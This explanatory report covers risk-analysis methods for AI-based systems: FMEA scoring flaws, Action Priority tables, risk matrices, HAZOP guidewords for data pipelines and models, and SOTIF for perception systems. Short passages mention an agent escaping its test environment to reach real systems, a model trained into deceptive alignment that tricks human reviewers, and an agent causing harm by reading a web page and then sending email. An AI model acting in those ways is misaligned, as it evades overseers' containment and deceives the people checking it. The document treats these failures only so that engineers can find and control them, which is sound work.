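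A hospital in Würzburg bought a radiotherapy machine that uses AI to outline organs on each day's scan and adapt the treatment plan while the patient waits. Before the first treatment, the staff listed 122 failure modes. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) compares that list with the 126 irregularities the staff recorded over the next year, 66 of them in adaptive treatments. Routine checks caught most of them. Many, but not all, were failures the staff had predicted. In one unpredicted case, the area to be treated had barely fitted the machine's field during planning, and no longer fitted after the patient shifted slightly. In another, a few stray clicks could freeze outlines that the software was supposed to recalculate every day.

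The updated ranking puts the software's own mistakes surprisingly low. Poor target outlines were the most common problem in adaptive treatments, with 24 reports, yet "software-generated target volumes incorrect" ranked 19th out of 111 failure modes. The highest risk was that a doctor who did not know the patient would have to stand in for one who did. The second and sixth highest risks came from steps the hospital had added after its first analysis. The update took the team about 100 hours, plus about another 100 to prepare the meetings. The reports include only problems that somebody noticed, so they are better evidence that the first list had gaps than that the second is complete. Some teams now also ask language models to suggest missing failure modes, as *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* describes for a radiotherapy planning tool.

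Software agents need different rows, because they act as well as predict. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list twelve failure modes for models and agents. In "zombie memory", an agent keeps reusing stale information because nothing removes it from storage. The warning sign is an unsupported claim that keeps coming back, and the controls include letting old entries expire. In an "evaluation-containment failure", an agent under test reaches real systems outside the test environment. The warning sign is network traffic across the boundary, and one control is a list of permitted destinations. The table is a good starting list, but it has no scores and no column for effects. A team would still have to work out the effects for its own agent, because they depend on what the agent can reach.

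A row can also be too broad for its score to be useful. In one example from *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), the component is the process that aligns a model with human wishes, such as training on human ratings. The failure mode is "deceptive alignment", caused by training that rewards outputs that trick the human reviewers. The paper rates severity as "catastrophic" and occurrence as "low but non-zero", and says the resulting criticality justifies significant investment. That investment may be justified, but the case for it rests entirely on the severity rating. The criticality score adds nothing, because the same two ratings would fit almost any imaginable disaster.

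### What the multiplication does to the X-ray model

These are plausible scores for the five rows of the X-ray example.

| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses untreated patients | 9 | 4 | 5 | 180 |
| Flags folds of skin | 6 | 6 | 5 | 180 |
| Ignores small collapses | 7 | 3 | 6 | 126 |
| Flag returns after dismissal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Result goes to the wrong patient | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |

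Missing the patients who most need help gets the same risk score as flagging skin folds. Worse, a mix-up that could kill someone ranks below a recurring nuisance flag, so a team that worked down the list until its budget ran out would fix the flag first.

The scores are *ordinal*, meaning they only give an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Wheeler (2011) points out in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that multiplication makes sense only on a scale with equal steps and a true zero, such as length, and ordinal scores have neither.

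The ranking depends partly on the arbitrary numbers used to label the scale. Suppose the hospital had labelled its worst severity 20 instead of 10 and left the other labels alone. The order of severities and the facts about the model would be the same, but the mix-up would now score 20 × 2 × 3 = 120 and rank well above the nuisance instead of below it.

The scores also match the underlying quantities poorly. On the occurrence scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, a score of 1 means a frequency below 0.01% and a score of 10 means one above 5%, so a tenfold rise in score represents at least a 500-fold rise in frequency. They themselves ask whether simply multiplying the scores is meaningful.

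Multiplying the scores also loses information. Three scores from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways. The product does not show which number was the severity, so 9 × 4 × 5 and 4 × 9 × 5 give the same result, and this alone reduces the 1,000 combinations to 220. Different sets of numbers can also have equal products, as with 2 × 2 × 9 and 3 × 3 × 4, which leaves only 120 distinct values, unevenly spread. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) notes that the next value below 1,000 is 900, and then 810. Lower values are closer together, and 60, 72 and 120 can each arise in 24 ways. Wheeler gives the example of 360, which is higher than the products of 862 of the 1,000 combinations. In a car, it could mean a dangerous failure without warning in one vehicle in three, with a moderately good chance that the designers catch it, or a cosmetic flaw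 in one vehicle in three that they cannot catch.

Adding the scores is better in one case, when each step on a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. The scores then behave like logarithms, and adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the quantities. Ciani and colleagues report that the international FMEA standard, IEC 60812, has included this option since 2018. In the X-ray example, adding breaks the tie, 18 to 17, and puts the mix-up above the nuisance, 15 to 12. But there are only 28 possible sums, and as many as 75 combinations of scores share the same sum. The team would also have to build logarithmic scales and give equal weight to a step in severity and a step in detection.

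Wheeler suggests avoiding arithmetic by scoring each factor from 1 to 5 and writing the digits side by side, with severity first, then occurrence, then detection. A code of 512 would outrank 455. This never lets a nuisance outrank a lethal failure, but a reader objected that severity can override everything else, so that a rare failure outranks a slightly less severe one that happens constantly. The objection is fair, and any ordering rule will face some version of it, because the trade-off between severity and frequency is a value judgement.

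### The Action Priority tables

Carmakers knew about these problems. AIAG (2008), the North American industry group whose manuals many suppliers follow, had already suggested that the RPN should not be the main way to assess risk. The older practice also required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020). Scoring was also inconvenient for suppliers who sold to both European and North American carmakers, because they had to assess their products with different scoring tables, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023).

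The joint handbook that AIAG (2019) announced with its German counterpart, the VDA, replaced the RPN with *Action Priority*. The team still scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but it looks up the scores in a table instead of multiplying them. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, the team must either improve its controls or write down why the existing ones are good enough. If it is medium, the team should do so, and if it is low, the team may. A failure scored 9, 6 and 1 has high priority even though its RPN is only 54, while one scored 3, 7 and 10 has low priority with an RPN of 210. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another automotive standard, also includes the method.

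For the X-ray model, Action Priority breaks the tie by rating missing untreated patients as high and flagging skin folds as medium. But it still rates the lethal mix-up, which has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detection score of 3, as low. The returning flag is also low. The mix-up's rating depends on the team's belief that it is rare and easy to catch. If the check on names and birth dates works less well than the team thinks, nothing in the procedure will reveal it.

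*Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for ordinary radiotherapy, without AI. Nine physicists from cancer centres in Ontario applied both methods to 63 failure modes. The traditional rule, which selects any failure in the top quarter by RPN or with a severity of at least 8, selected 30. Action Priority selected seven of those 30. The study favours the shorter list, partly because the traditional method took more than twice as long, but the shorter list omits a collision between the machine and a patient, which had a severity of 9.

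The shorter list also depended on how the physicists combined their scores. They got seven failures by using the lowest occurrence score anyone gave, the highest severity score and the average detection score. When they used the worst score anyone gave for all three ratings, Action Priority selected 38 failures and the traditional rule selected 30. Without incident data, nobody can say which list was the right length. The Action Priority tables are an improvement because they make the industry's priorities explicit and avoid meaningless arithmetic, but they still rely on the same guessed scores.

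Rangel and colleagues also note that none of the three scores reflects how many patients a failure affects, and they suggest adding a fourth that does. A wrongly chosen treatment plan harms one patient, but a badly calibrated machine can harm everyone treated with it until the next inspection. A flaw in an AI model can nearly always harm many patients, because every hospital running the same version has it.

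### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a *risk matrix* instead of a list. This is a grid with probability on one axis and consequence on the other, and the colour of each cell gives the priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found risk matrices in fields including terrorism, highway construction and climate change, but little research on whether they improve decisions. He showed mathematically that they can make decisions worse.

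The smallest matrix, two by two, shows how. Probability and consequence each run from 0 to 1, and both scales are split at 0.5. A risk below 0.5 on both is low, one above 0.5 on both is high, and anything else is medium. Probability and consequence are actual quantities here, so multiplying them is valid and gives the expected loss.

When probability = 0.75 − consequence, so that worse outcomes are less likely, the matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Suppose one risk has a probability and a consequence of 0.375 each. The matrix rates it low because both are below 0.5, and its expected loss is about 0.14. Another risk has a probability of 0.65 and a consequence of 0.10. The matrix rates it medium because the probability is above 0.5, but its expected loss is only 0.065, less than half that of the risk rated low.

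The same problem occurs all along this line, not just at these two points. If *p* is the probability, the expected loss is *p*(0.75 − *p*), which equals 0.125 when *p* is 0.25 or 0.5. Between those values the expected loss is higher, but the matrix rates the risk "low". Outside them, where the matrix rates the risk "medium", the expected loss is never more than 0.125. So whenever the matrix ranks one of these risks above another, the order is wrong, while random guessing would get about half the comparisons right.

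The line was chosen to make the matrix look bad, and a finer grid would make smaller mistakes, but Cox thought that real risks often resemble the line. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, he grants that matrices can be very useful when likelier risks are also worse, but calls them "worse than useless" when likelier risks are milder. Organisations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents, so the accidents that remain common tend to be minor. The X-ray model fits this pattern because the mix-up that could kill is rare, while the flags that merely annoy are frequent. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that even without this pattern, a matrix can give a smaller risk the higher rating.

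Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends matrices as a way to run a meeting. They keep a workshop on track and provoke a discussion that he says is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also notes that many readers think Cox condemned matrices outright, when Cox concluded that people should use them with caution and explain the judgements built into them. Talbot's defence supports having the discussion, since a nurse and an engineer who put the same failure in different cells will probably learn something by finding out why. It does little to justify using the colours to decide which failures to ignore. Wheeler is similarly forgiving of FMEA. He calls the RPN nonsense, but thinks that going through the rows before production, when no data exist, "beats the alternative of doing nothing".

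### Estimates instead of scores

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing scores with ranges of real quantities and with probability distributions that show the uncertainty. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues give the simplest version:

risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity when one occurs

This looks like an RPN without the detection score. The difference is that both quantities have units, so the product means something.

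The hospital could do a rough version of this in an afternoon. Suppose it takes 40,000 chest X-rays a year and 2% of them, or 800, show a collapsed lung. Tests suggest that the model misses 3% to 6% of these, or 24 to 48 patients. If the delay seriously harms 5% to 10% of those patients, roughly one to five are seriously harmed each year. For the mix-up, suppose that between one result in 100,000 and one in 10,000 goes to the wrong record, and that the identity check misses a tenth of these. An uncaught mix-up would then happen between once every 25 years and once every two and a half years. The returning flag harms nobody and takes up perhaps 50 hours of radiologists' time.

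These figures are invented too, but a hospital could replace each with a measurement. They put missed patients first, as one would expect. They also keep the deadly mix-up from being ranked below a nuisance, because patients and hours are counted in separate units. Someone still has to decide how many hours of work it is worth to prevent one mix-up. The width of a range also helps show what to measure next. The estimate for mix-ups varies tenfold, so a cheap audit of old records might be the best next step.

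An average can mislead when most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, which Pan and colleagues say is common for AI agents. In that case, a team should report the worst plausible outcomes alongside the average. It also needs to record how many tasks the system performs, because five incidents in a hundred tasks is a far higher rate than five in a million. Published accounts of AI incidents often leave out the number of tasks.

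For some failures, there is nothing to measure yet. For example, nobody can estimate a useful range for the probability of deceptive alignment in a future model, and a score of 2 would hide that. It is better to write "unknown" in the occurrence column, keep the row because the failure would be severe, and list a search for evidence as the action.

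## HAZOP guidewords for data pipelines and learned models

An FMEA row starts with a failure that someone on the team has already thought of. HAZOP's guidewords give the team a prompt for each row. Guidewords work well on training data and on the scenes in front of a camera. They don't work as well inside a model, because a guideword such as "less" only helps if someone can say how much there should have been.

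### How a session runs

A leader, a recorder and several people who know the system divide the design into *nodes*, such as a length of pipe or a step in a data pipeline. For each node they write down the *intent*, meaning what should happen there in normal operation. They then apply each guideword to each parameter, such as flow. For every credible deviation, they record the causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any further action.

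ASEMS's *HAZOP*, a guide from the UK Ministry of Defence, works through the refuelling of a ship at sea. The intent is to pump fuel from a tanker at 500 litres a minute. One cause of "no flow" is a closed valve at the pump's inlet, which could starve the pump until it breaks and leaks. The existing safeguards are the operator's training and a stop button, so the guide recommends an automatic cut-out. A less obvious deviation is "reverse flow", in which fuel can siphon back and spill when someone disconnects the hose. A non-return valve would prevent this.

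### One step of a data pipeline

The same procedure works for labelling the X-rays used to train the collapsed-lung model. Suppose the team states the intent as "Before training starts, a radiologist looks at one image per patient and records every abnormality visible in it."

| Guideword | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Some images have no label | Radiologist skips blurred images | Training software reads a blank as "normal" | None |
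| More | One patient supplies 14 images | Archive lists each daily X-ray as a new patient | Model learns that patient's anatomy; test scores look too good if copies reach the test set | Software compares patient numbers, but only within one hospital |
| Part of | Label records pneumonia but not the small collapse beside it | Radiologist stops looking after the first finding | Model learns that patients with pneumonia have no collapse | Second reader checks a sample |
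| Other than | Label describes that evening's CT scan, after treatment | Script copies the patient's latest report | Images of collapsed lungs carry the label "normal" | None |
| Late | Difficult images come back after training has begun | Radiologist leaves doubtful cases until last | Model trains mostly on easy cases | Manager tracks the percentage labelled |

The last safeguard is weaker than it looks, because a manager who sees that 95% of the images have labels may approve training without knowing that the unlabeled 5% are the hard ones. The team could instead have the software block training until the whole batch is labeled.

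All five rows depend on how the team worded the intent. If the team had written "each image carries the diagnosis from the hospital's records", the script that copies the CT report would have met the intent, and the guideword "other than" would have revealed no deviation.

In *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety*, Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues (2023) applied HAZOP guidewords to the real medical data used to train a tool that predicts which people with type 2 diabetes are at high risk of high blood pressure. They concentrated on body mass index, the most important input to their model. With "early", they found measurements that were out of date by the time of diagnosis. With "part of", they found missing measurements, which the developers had filled in with estimates that could make predictions worse for very heavy or very light patients. They had no use for "as well as" and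 needed no new guidewords.

The database held more than 14,000 kinds of clinical record. Checking each against the team's nine guidewords or pairs of guidewords would have meant 126,000 combinations, or over 10,000 hours of meetings at five minutes each. The team cut the list to 20 kinds, partly by choosing those that appeared most often. This made the work possible but removed the rarely collected records, where gaps are likely to be worst. Ryan Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set might have revealed other patterns. Their clinical expert also pointed out that a missing value can be a warning, which an estimate would hide, because a patient who is ill with something else may miss appointments.

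### A checklist for computer vision

The fullest test of HAZOP on this kind of technology is *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015), which starts from a general model of a computer vision system. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, and bounces off objects. It then enters the camera's optics and becomes data in the camera's electronics, and an algorithm interprets the data. These six stages and the interactions between objects are the seven "locations" that the paper analyses.

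They used "hazard" for anything that loses information along this path. This is closer to the older sense of a potential source of harm, since a shiny floor, for example, doesn't hurt anyone by itself. They recorded each hazard at the location where it first arises. This was a good decision because few guidewords identify distinct errors when a team applies them to a model's output. A yes-or-no classifier can be wrong in only two ways, while the light reaching the camera can differ from what was expected in many.

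The seven locations had 52 parameters between them. The team combined these with 17 guidewords, seven standard and ten for space and time, which made 884 combinations. The team took a year to work through them, with at least three members on each location. Some combinations had no meaning and others had several, and the final checklist had 947 entries. "Spatial periodic", combined with the positions of objects, suggested a row of identical objects that an algorithm might confuse with one another. "Close", combined with reflectance, suggested a mirror so near the camera that the algorithm mistakes the reflected scene for a real one.

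Zendel and colleagues then used the checklist to score test datasets for stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching points between the images from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the entries relevant, rejected 552, and could not decide on the other 106 from the images alone. They then looked for the 289 in three widely used datasets. They found 34 in the 2006 version of Middlebury, a set of indoor scenes, and 57 in the 2014 version. KITTI, a set of street scenes, had the most, 76, or about a quarter, so a good score on KITTI was no evidence about the other three-quarters.

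To check that the hazards mattered, the experts outlined the affected areas of the images, and the team ran six stereo algorithms on the images. The error rate inside the outlines was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate for the whole image, averaging about 1.6. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had roughly the same error rate as the whole image, so the higher error rate came from where the experts had drawn the outlines. In 2017 the team extended the analysis and found the difference statistically significant overall, though not for one of the six algorithms.

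This is good evidence that the experts marked difficult places, but weaker evidence that the guidewords helped. Blank walls and reflections are well-known problems in stereo vision, and nobody compared the checklist with one the same experts might have written without prompts. The experiment also didn't test hazards that were missing from all the datasets, which are the ones a team most needs a checklist for. KITTI's true distances came from a laser scanner that also works poorly on reflections and dark surfaces, so only 37% of the pixels inside the outlines had a true distance to compare with. All six algorithms followed written rules, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about learned components.

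The checklist's later uses are more relevant to learned components. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) describes how the group compared five stereo datasets, found that they concentrated on ordinary situations, and then built a new dataset, WildDash, around the hazards. WildDash contains driving scenes from around the world and tests programs that label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. Its benchmark measures how far a program's performance drops for each hazard. It also includes *negative* test cases, which are images outside the program's specified use, where the right response is to report a failure. WildDash 2 has more than 20 times as many test cases, and the group used it to train prototype detectors that automatically search video for hazards. The checklist has grown to 1,470 entries. If no image in a dataset matches an entry, that entry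 describes what to collect next.

### Three levels of an underwater vehicle

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* introduces HILLS, a method that runs a separate HAZOP at each of three levels: the whole system, the development of the model, and the model's internal layers. The paper applies HILLS to an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock.

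At the system level, the analysis works much like an ordinary HAZOP. For example, if no data arrives from the camera, the vehicle takes no action and the current pushes it off course. The remedies include a backup guidance system that uses sound and a rule to keep a safe distance when uncertain.

HILLS adds the guidewords "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable" for the two lower levels. "Perturbed" is useful because a team working through words designed for accidents can easily forget that an attacker may have altered the data. "Incapable" is an odd name for data that nobody can label, such as the blurred X-rays, but such data is a real problem. The other three add little. "Incomplete" is close to "part of", and "wrong" is a vaguer version of "other than".

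The analysis of the model's layers is the least convincing. One row lists too few layers as the cause of imprecise feature extraction, and more layers as the remedy. Another lists too large a learning rate (how much the model changes at each training step) as the cause, and a suitable rate as the remedy. Anyone who trains models already knows this. Nobody decided in advance what a given layer should extract, so the team has no intent to compare the layer's behavior with. It can only notice that the final output is wrong and work backwards. HILLS allows a team to skip this level if it has dealt with every hazard at the higher levels, and most teams probably should.

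HILLS also uses guidewords to connect the levels. If "no action" appears at one level and "no localisation" at another, the shared guideword "no" is a reason to check whether one causes the other. But according to the paper, the choice of guidewords is subjective, and this works only when analysts happen to pick the same one.

### Whether AI needs its own guidewords

Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, proposes words that name problems specific to AI. Chambers works in the science division of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, but the proposal does not necessarily reflect the regulator's policy. The paper's example is a small self-driving vehicle that carries parts around a factory. Most of the new words can be rebuilt by combining a standard guideword with a well-chosen parameter, as the right-hand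 column shows.

| Proposed guideword | Deviation in the factory example | Standard guideword and parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space | "Other than" + surface detected |
| Bias Amplification | Vehicle detects dark objects poorly | "Less" + training images of dark objects |
| Overconfidence | Vehicle attempts a risky manoeuvre near an obstacle | "More" + model's confidence |
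| Drift | Vehicle's performance worsens over time | "Less" + accuracy since last training |
| Generalisation Failure | Vehicle responds badly to an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles | "Other than" + layout of obstacles |

A standard guideword is useful because it is general. A team can apply "more" to confidence and think of overconfidence, or apply it to speed and think of speeding. "Drift" already names the problem, so a team that uses it will find little besides drift. In the factory worksheet, Chambers pairs each of the five words with just one parameter. A full HAZOP would try all 25 pairs, but it is hard to see what "overconfidence" combined with "training data quality" would mean.

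There is still a case for the new words. Chambers wants a method that traditional engineers can use alongside AI specialists, and a plant engineer who doesn't know that models produce confidence scores won't think to combine "more" with one. The new words also make a good checklist for the end of a session. But adding parameters would probably help more than adding guidewords. *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, lists data properties whose loss can be hazardous, including timeliness, completeness and traceability. "No traceability" for the X-ray labels means that nobody can tell which radiologist labelled which image. If one radiologist turns out to have misunderstood the instructions, the hospital can't find the labels to correct. In 2022, SCSC added a "Goldilocks" property, meaning neither too much data nor too little, to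 its list of properties and "insufficient" to its list of guidewords.

*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) notes that HAZOP has no systematic way to adapt guidewords to a new field, so the choice depends on the expertise of whoever starts the study. A team should at least write down why it chose its guidewords, as Molloy (2022) does for the perception systems of autonomous vehicles.

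### Language models

Worked HAZOPs of language models are scarce. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes HAZOP in a catalogue of risk-management strategies for systems built on language models. Most recent work that combines HAZOP with language models uses the model as the analyst. Examples are *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) and *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026).

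HAZOP should work when the model has a narrow job. Suppose a hospital uses a model to list a patient's current medicines in a discharge letter, and the intent is "the letter gives every current medicine and its dose, and nothing else". The guideword "no" corresponds to a missing medicine, "more" to an invented one, "part of" to a medicine without its dose, and "other than" to a medicine from another patient's record. A tester can check for each of these errors.

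A general assistant has no such intent. "Less" and "reverse" can barely be applied to "Answer the user's question helpfully", because people disagree about what a helpful answer is. The team could write an intent for each use, but there may be thousands of uses, and users will invent more. HAZOP also examines one deviation at a time. ASEMS warns that the method focuses on single failures and may need a fault tree to cover combinations. An agent that reads a web page and then sends an email can cause harm through the sequence, even if each step looks normal on its own.

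### Signs of form-filling

Going through hundreds of combinations is tedious, and a tired team can fill in a worksheet without learning anything. The easiest sign to spot is a row whose entries repeat one another. In one HILLS row, the deviation is a wrong setting, the resulting problem is an inappropriate setting, and the cause is a user's mistake with the setting. A useful row would specify the setting, how someone could get it wrong, and what the vehicle would then do. Remedies that merely reverse the cause, such as choosing a suitable learning rate, have the same fault.

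A safeguard that appears in every row also deserves suspicion. Ryan Conmy and colleagues list the clinician's discussion with the patient as a mitigation in all six rows they publish. That discussion might well reveal that the patient's recorded weight is out of date, but it is much less likely to reveal that the training data left out an ethnic group, unless somebody has told the clinician. Four of the rows also rely on an expert reviewing the database by hand, which they say may be impractical for a database of that size.

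Blank cells, however, are a good sign. The vision team recorded some combinations as meaningless, and the diabetes team gave up on the guideword "as well as". According to ASEMS, one aim of HAZOP is to identify questions the team cannot yet settle and the information it needs to settle them. If a worksheet on a new kind of model has an answer in every cell and no open questions, the team probably put finishing the worksheet ahead of recording what it didn't know.

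A leader who suspects this can give one node to two people separately and compare their rows. If both produce only general statements such as "poor data leads to poor accuracy", more guidewords will not help, and the team needs someone who has labelled the images. The leader can also pick ten rows at random and count how many would lead to a new test, a design change or a question for a named person. If none would, the team should rewrite the intent of each node before continuing.

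## Finding the conditions that make a perception model err without any fault

ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic parts. It is of little help when the camera takes a sharp picture and the neural network runs as programmed, but the car still fails to detect a pedestrian. The industry therefore added ISO 21448, which appeared as a provisional specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. It covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate for some situations. The standard includes foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, but excludes deliberate attacks.

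### Insufficiencies, triggers and domains

A *functional insufficiency* is a limit in a component's specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. For example, a pedestrian detector may work poorly on low-contrast images, and a low sun behind a pedestrian may cause it to miss them. Engineers can't control the sun's position, but they can compensate for the insufficiency by adding a sensor that doesn't depend on contrast.

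The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. ISO 21448 divides the scenarios within it into four areas. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) uses these areas to frame its review of 51 papers. The examples here are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
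|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses at noon and the car brakes | Area 2: a pedestrian crosses in front of a low sun and the car brakes late |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has thought of a pedestrian carrying a ladder, but the car would brake | Area 3: nobody has thought of a pedestrian behind a large umbrella, and the car would not brake |

The aim is to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known (area 2) and unknown (area 3). Testing can move a scenario from area 3 to area 2, and a successful design change then moves it to area 1, which contains known scenarios that are not hazardous.

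### The procedure

The team starts with a hazardous behaviour, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, and judges how much harm it could do. If the risk is too high to accept, the team looks for insufficiencies that could produce the behaviour and for conditions that could trigger each one. It then tests the system in those conditions.

Suppose the tests show that the detector misses pedestrians when the sun is low and the road is wet. The team can retrain the model or add radar. Patel and colleagues describe a study in which researchers made a car's positioning software recognise fog and adjust how it filtered its measurements. The team can also narrow the domain, for example by ruling out driving towards a low sun. After any of these changes, it repeats the tests, searches for conditions that nobody listed, and estimates the remaining risk.

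Narrowing the domain is often the quickest remedy, but it works only if the car can detect when it has left the domain. Speed and location are easy to check, whereas glare is harder because the camera it blinds may be the only instrument that could detect it.

### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied this process to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They published the code, the images and the *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. When SMIRK's radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and the car brakes at full power if the network finds one.

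The team identified two hazardous behaviours, either of which can kill. SMIRK can miss a pedestrian, or it can brake for something else, such as a traffic cone ("ghost braking"). A driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses, but has no chance to counteract ghost braking.

SMIRK's developers made the domain as easy as they could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line. This leaves out most of the triggering conditions a real car would meet, so SMIRK tests the process better than it tests the detector.

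The requirements allowed the system to miss a pedestrian within 50 metres in at most 7% of images, and to make at most one false detection within 80 metres per thousand images. On images held back for verification, the network alone exceeded the second limit, making about two false detections per thousand images.

The team had anticipated this and added a second network, an *autoencoder*, to catch unfamiliar inputs. An autoencoder compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction is accurate for images like those it trained on and poor for others, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar object. SMIRK doesn't brake for an object that the autoencoder rejects. False detections fell to about one in 7,000 images, but missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 0.18% of images to 3.2% because the autoencoder also rejected some real people.

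The 3.2% is within the limit, but it is an average over three figures that neither network had trained on: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. In the published counts, the worker accounts for more than 90% of the additional misses. Each figure appears in about a third of the images, so SMIRK missed the worker in roughly 8% of his close images, which is over the limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, on whom the detector performed worst at long range, and the system met them. Another requirement allows repeated misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but Borg and colleagues used a limit of 3% in their results. The complete system had repeated misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it meets only the looser limit.

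For the braking tests, the team chose 25 of 2,430 combinations of position, speed, angle and appearance, so that every pair of values occurred at least once. This keeps the number of tests small, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three factors combine. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 tests and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which had barely slowed when it hit them. In 13 further scenarios with cones, cubes and other shapes, SMIRK never braked.

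Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse how the argument would carry over to a real car, or to one with several assistance systems. The simulator contains only scripted objects, so the network was exposed to very little variety in objects other than pedestrians. All the pedestrians also had the same radar signature. An early autoencoder that processed the whole image showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not pick out the shapes. The final version processes only the area around a detected object, and SMIRK switches it off within 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

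### Where candidate conditions come from

SMIRK's developers could list nearly everything that might vary because they had scripted the simulated world. Developers of real cars have to look in several places for conditions that might make the model err.

Expert lists, such as the CV-HAZOP checklist, are quick to use and can include conditions too rare to appear in any recording. But they don't show how often each condition occurs, and they include only what the experts thought of. STPA starts from the car's control actions, so it can find conditions in which the car perceives a danger correctly but responds badly. However, only a few of the many scenarios it produces are rare, extreme cases.

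Field data includes conditions that nobody imagined and some evidence of how common they are. But a car has to encounter a condition before the data can include it, which may endanger people. The car's log may also have no record of a pedestrian it never detected. Searching in simulation avoids this danger and can test thousands of combinations of conditions, but only conditions the simulator can depict.

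Comparing these sources also helps check the expert list, which is probably too short if conditions missing from it keep appearing in field data.

### Generating edge cases with language models

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander automated the search in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (October 2026). They tested it on a simulated robot trained by trial and error to visit numbered tiles around a circular room, in order, without hitting obstacles. One language model wrote layouts for the room and another criticised them. The robot attempted each layout 50 times. The program requested similar layouts if the robot succeeded no more than 45 times, hit obstacles more than 24 times, or reached fewer than three-quarters of the tiles on average. Otherwise it requested something new.

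The paper gives a formal test for a triggering condition. Let *g*(*t*) be the safety margin at time *t*, such as the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle minus the required clearance. For a scenario *θ* that lasts until time *T*:

TC(*θ*) = 1 if *g*(*t*) < 0 at any time between 0 and *T*, and 0 otherwise.

A program can apply this test automatically, but the paper's label for a score of 0, "known safe", is too strong. The robot chooses its actions partly at random, so it may pass a layout once and fail it the next time. A failure rate over the 50 attempts would be more informative. A score of 1 doesn't identify the cause. To find it, an engineer would have to change one feature at a time and rerun the scenario.

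The lowest-scoring layout had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point. In 50 attempts, the robot hit obstacles 89 times and ran out of time 15 times. Hodge and colleagues found that the robot could not tell when it was boxed in, a problem its developers can work on.

The researchers compared 512 generated layouts with two sets of 512 random ones, and the generated layouts caused more failures and more collisions. However, the language model usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most allowed, so part of its advantage may have come from filling the room. Random layouts with the same numbers would have been a fairer comparison. Some generated layouts also exceeded the limit of 10 obstacles, and failures in those fall outside the robot's domain. The random layouts covered the possibilities more evenly, and the paper sensibly recommends using both.

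The generator is partly a response to ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles that complements ISO 21448. Hodge and colleagues describe it as requiring developers to use synthetic edge cases to look for gaps in the training data and the model, and to check how well the model copes with unfamiliar inputs. The specification does not prescribe methods, so developers must justify their choice of simulator and their decision to stop searching.

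### Glare, floods and school buses

In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, began investigating Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which drives under a human driver's supervision. Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla had told the agency of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. Tesla had begun switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021. Just Auto notes that Tesla added software to detect when the cameras' view was degraded.

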